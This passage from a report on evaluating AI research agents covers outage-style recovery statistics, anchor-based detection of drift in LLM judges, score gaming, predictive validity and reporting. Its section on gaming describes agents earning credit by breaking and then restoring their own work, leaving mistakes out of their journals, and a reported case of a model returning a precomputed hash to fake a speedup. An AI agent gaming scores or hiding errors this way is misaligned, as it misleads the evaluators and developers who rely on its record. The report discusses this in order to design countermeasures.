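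A median is less sensitive to extreme values, but Nash argues that it still can't reliably show whether a team has improved. It also hides the worst cases. In the research-agent example, the median is 20 minutes, but a typical set of ten recoveries takes 580 minutes, 400 of them from a single recovery.

Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, argues for this reason against removing extreme values. If $X$ is the length of an outage, a customer who arrives at a random moment during an outage has to wait on average

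$$\frac{E[X^2]}{2E[X]}$$

until it ends. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives an example with a median outage of 30 minutes and one outage in a hundred lasting over ten hours. The mean is just over an hour, but Brooker says customers experience about six. By the formula, the remaining wait is only about three hours. Six hours is the average full length of the outage in which such a customer arrives. Either way, the long outages matter most to users, just as one six-hour detour can do more damage to a research run than ten short ones.

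Evaluators should therefore report the median delay, the longest delay, the share of the run lost and the number of setbacks unresolved at the end. They should use the Kaplan-Meier method for censored delays and separate delays by cause. Harvey (2026) explains in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that DORA, a research programme on software delivery, changed its recovery measure in 2023 because the old one mixed failures caused by software changes with outside events such as data-centre outages.

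The length of a delay is also a poor measure of the harm it does. Nash found essentially no correlation between how long incidents lasted and how severe they were. Evaluators of research agents can plant faults to get more data, whereas service engineers have to wait for more incidents.

### A judge that changes

Some process metrics rely on a language model to label events, such as whether a stretch of work counts as goal drift. If the provider updates that model, the measured rate of drift can change even if the agent stays the same. Fei and colleagues built a judge that inspects artifacts, and it agreed fairly well with human experts, but that result applies only to the version and prompt they tested.

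In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) compared ways to detect such a change. A common check is to test the gap between the judge's scores and human scores over a moving window of recent items, at the 5% significance level, after every new observation. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one becomes large over hundreds of tests. In sequences of 1,200 items where nothing had changed, this check raised a false alarm in 75% of those made up of assistant answers and 67% of those made up of summaries.

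The alternative uses 200 fixed items with human scores, called anchors. After every five new items, the current judge scores one anchor again. Because the anchors and their human scores never change, only a change in the judge can alter the average gap between them. The method treats each new score as a bet that the judge has changed, starting with a wealth of 1:

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \lambda_i\,(g_0 - g_i)\right)$$

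Here $g_i$ is the judge's score minus the human score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and $g_0$ is the average of this gap at the start. The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, is chosen before the new score is known. The wealth tends to grow if the judge has become harsher, and a second bet with the sign reversed tests whether the judge has become more lenient. If nothing has changed, the expected wealth stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the evaluator checks. The assistant answers had five scoring criteria and therefore ten bets, so the total risk of a false alarm was at most 10%. The observed false alarm rate was about 3% for both types of text.

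The method needs enough anchors to work. When the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 sequences of answers and in 50 of 60 sequences of summaries. With only 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, it detected the change in four of 60 sequences of each type. Too few anchors can also make a harsher judge look like a worse product. In a test on answers with an artificially harsher judge, the smaller set led to this error in 48 of 60 sequences, and the larger set never did.

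These experiments used short texts, not research runs. Rescoring 200 complete runs could take up to 300 hours at Fei and colleagues' limit of 90 minutes per run. Short excerpts with the relevant files would be more practical anchors. For a study with a fixed set of runs, it may be enough to record the judge's exact version and prompt, and relabel all the runs if either changes.

### Gaming the scores

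If developers train or select agents on process scores, the agents may learn to score well without doing good research. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck warn of the same problem in human engineering teams, where simple measures such as mean time to recovery create "perverse incentives".

An agent can raise its Feedback Control score, for example, by causing a small problem and immediately fixing it. Suppose that after its second checkpoint, which scored 0.52, the agent in the example run had deliberately broken its work, scored 0.40, and then restored the version that scored 0.52. It would get full recovery credit for the drop. This would raise its average credit from 0.25 to 0.50 and its Feedback Control score from 0.564 to 0.689, even though its work was no better than before.

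Other scores have similar weaknesses:

| What the agent could do | What would look better | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Save fewer checkpoints | Fewer score drops | The harness saves the files at fixed times and records every test |
| Cause easy setbacks and fix them | Recovery credit | Plant the same faults for every agent |
| Make fewer or vaguer claims | Share of claims grounded when written | Require answers to a fixed list of questions and report the number of claims |
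| Open a source without using it | Grounding lag | Check a sample of claims against the source |
| Leave mistakes out of the journal | Apparent number of errors | Identify events from commands and file changes |

The last of these could do the most lasting damage. If an agent loses points whenever it admits a mistake, training will favour agents that admit fewer mistakes, and evaluators will lose the record they need to find out what went wrong. It would be safer to use the journal only for diagnosis and to keep at least some process scores out of training.

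Agents can also pass a trick on to later runs. In Li and colleagues' experiment with notes from earlier tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote down "semantic mocking" as a useful lesson. When later asked to speed up a program that computes a cryptographic fingerprint, it calculated the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned the stored answer once timing began. Its best@3 on that task rose by 0.62, but the calculation was no faster.

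McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, list 57 ways in which benchmarks can mislead their users, and 196 countermeasures. Two of the countermeasures are to keep the evaluator private and to limit how often developers can run the test. The team estimates that limiting access makes overuse of a benchmark 70% less likely, based on expert judgement rather than an experiment. For process metrics, full secrecy would prevent other researchers from recomputing the scores, because they need the formulas. Evaluators can publish the formulas and still keep secret the verifier's test data, the timing of planted faults and the choice of runs for manual checks.

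### Do process scores predict anything?

A process score would be more convincing if it predicted something that evaluators care about and didn't already know. This is hard to test because difficult tasks tend to produce both more setbacks and worse results. A score could then appear to predict failure when it only reflects the difficulty of the task.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measures how large this effect can be. It uses AUROC, the chance that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the paper's opening example, an agent solved one software task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that assigns a 10% risk to every attempt at the first task and 90% to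 every attempt at the second has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs without looking at any of them, but 0.50 within each task.

The same happened in a larger collection of 80,036 coding runs, where a predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task scored 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks. Predictors that read the early part of a run scored only about 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks. After 20 turns, their within-task score rose to 0.65 in this collection but stayed at chance in a second collection of 67,074 runs. Stopping runs that seemed likely to fail would save enough computation to be worthwhile only if predictors scored about 0.84 to 0.93.

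Evaluators should therefore test process scores on repeated runs of the same agent and task, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did for computing time. Only tasks with both good and bad runs are useful for this. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, three runs have a 27% chance of including both a success and a failure. The test must also exclude any process score that draws on the outcome. Peak retention, for example, uses the final score in its formula, so a correlation between the two comes partly from the formula itself.

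Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied coding and tool-use agents whose runs either passed or failed. Their results don't show whether a process score for a research run predicts that others can reproduce its findings or that experts will trust them. To test this, researchers could collect several runs per task and compute the process scores first. A separate team would then repeat the experiments, and experts would grade the reports without seeing the scores. The process scores would be useful predictors if, within each task, they improved on predictions from the final score alone.

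Some process measures are useful even if they predict nothing, because they detect defects that matter in themselves, such as an abstract that still quotes an outdated result or a claim whose source the agent never opened.

### What to report

Evaluators should report process scores separately instead of combining them. The average of Li and colleagues' three process scores is 0.790 for GPT-5.5 and 0.788 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a combined score would hide the differences that the separate scores show. A fixed weighting for research agents would also be premature, given that DORA's researchers, with a decade of data, had to revise how their measures of software delivery fit together. In DORA's first study, in 2014, one of the four measures didn't correlate with the other three well enough to form a single scale. DORA later grouped recovery time with stability, and since 2024 it has grouped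 it with speed.

A profile of the example run could look like this:

| Measure | Result | Events behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.58, after a peak of 0.66 | 8 checkpoints |
| Recovery credit | 0.25 | 2 drops, 1 never recovered |
| Time away from the research question | 135 minutes, 90 of them before the agent noticed | 1 episode |
| Repair latency | Median 120 minutes | 4 stale artifacts, 1 censored at 420 minutes |
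| Claims grounded when written | 1 of 3 | 3 claims |
| Claims grounded at the end | 2 of 3 | 1 claim censored at 360 minutes |

One run is enough for a diagnosis but not for a comparison between agents. A comparison should also include:

- the number of tasks and runs, with confidence intervals calculated over tasks;
- every failed or excluded run, and the reason for excluding it;
- the versions of the model, the harness and its instructions;
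- the version and prompt of any judge, with its agreement with human labels;
- who or what recorded each type of event, and how many links between files were inferred;
- the limits on time, money and computing power, and how much of each the agent used.

Costs can change the conclusion of a comparison. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7's best@3 was only 0.018 higher than GPT-5.5's, but its average cost per task was $89.90, compared with $16.50 for GPT-5.5. The cost of a success should include failed attempts. In one condition of *AstronOS*, the agent used about 59,000 tokens (the units of text for which providers charge) per attempt, but only half of the attempts succeeded, so it used about 119,000 tokens per success.
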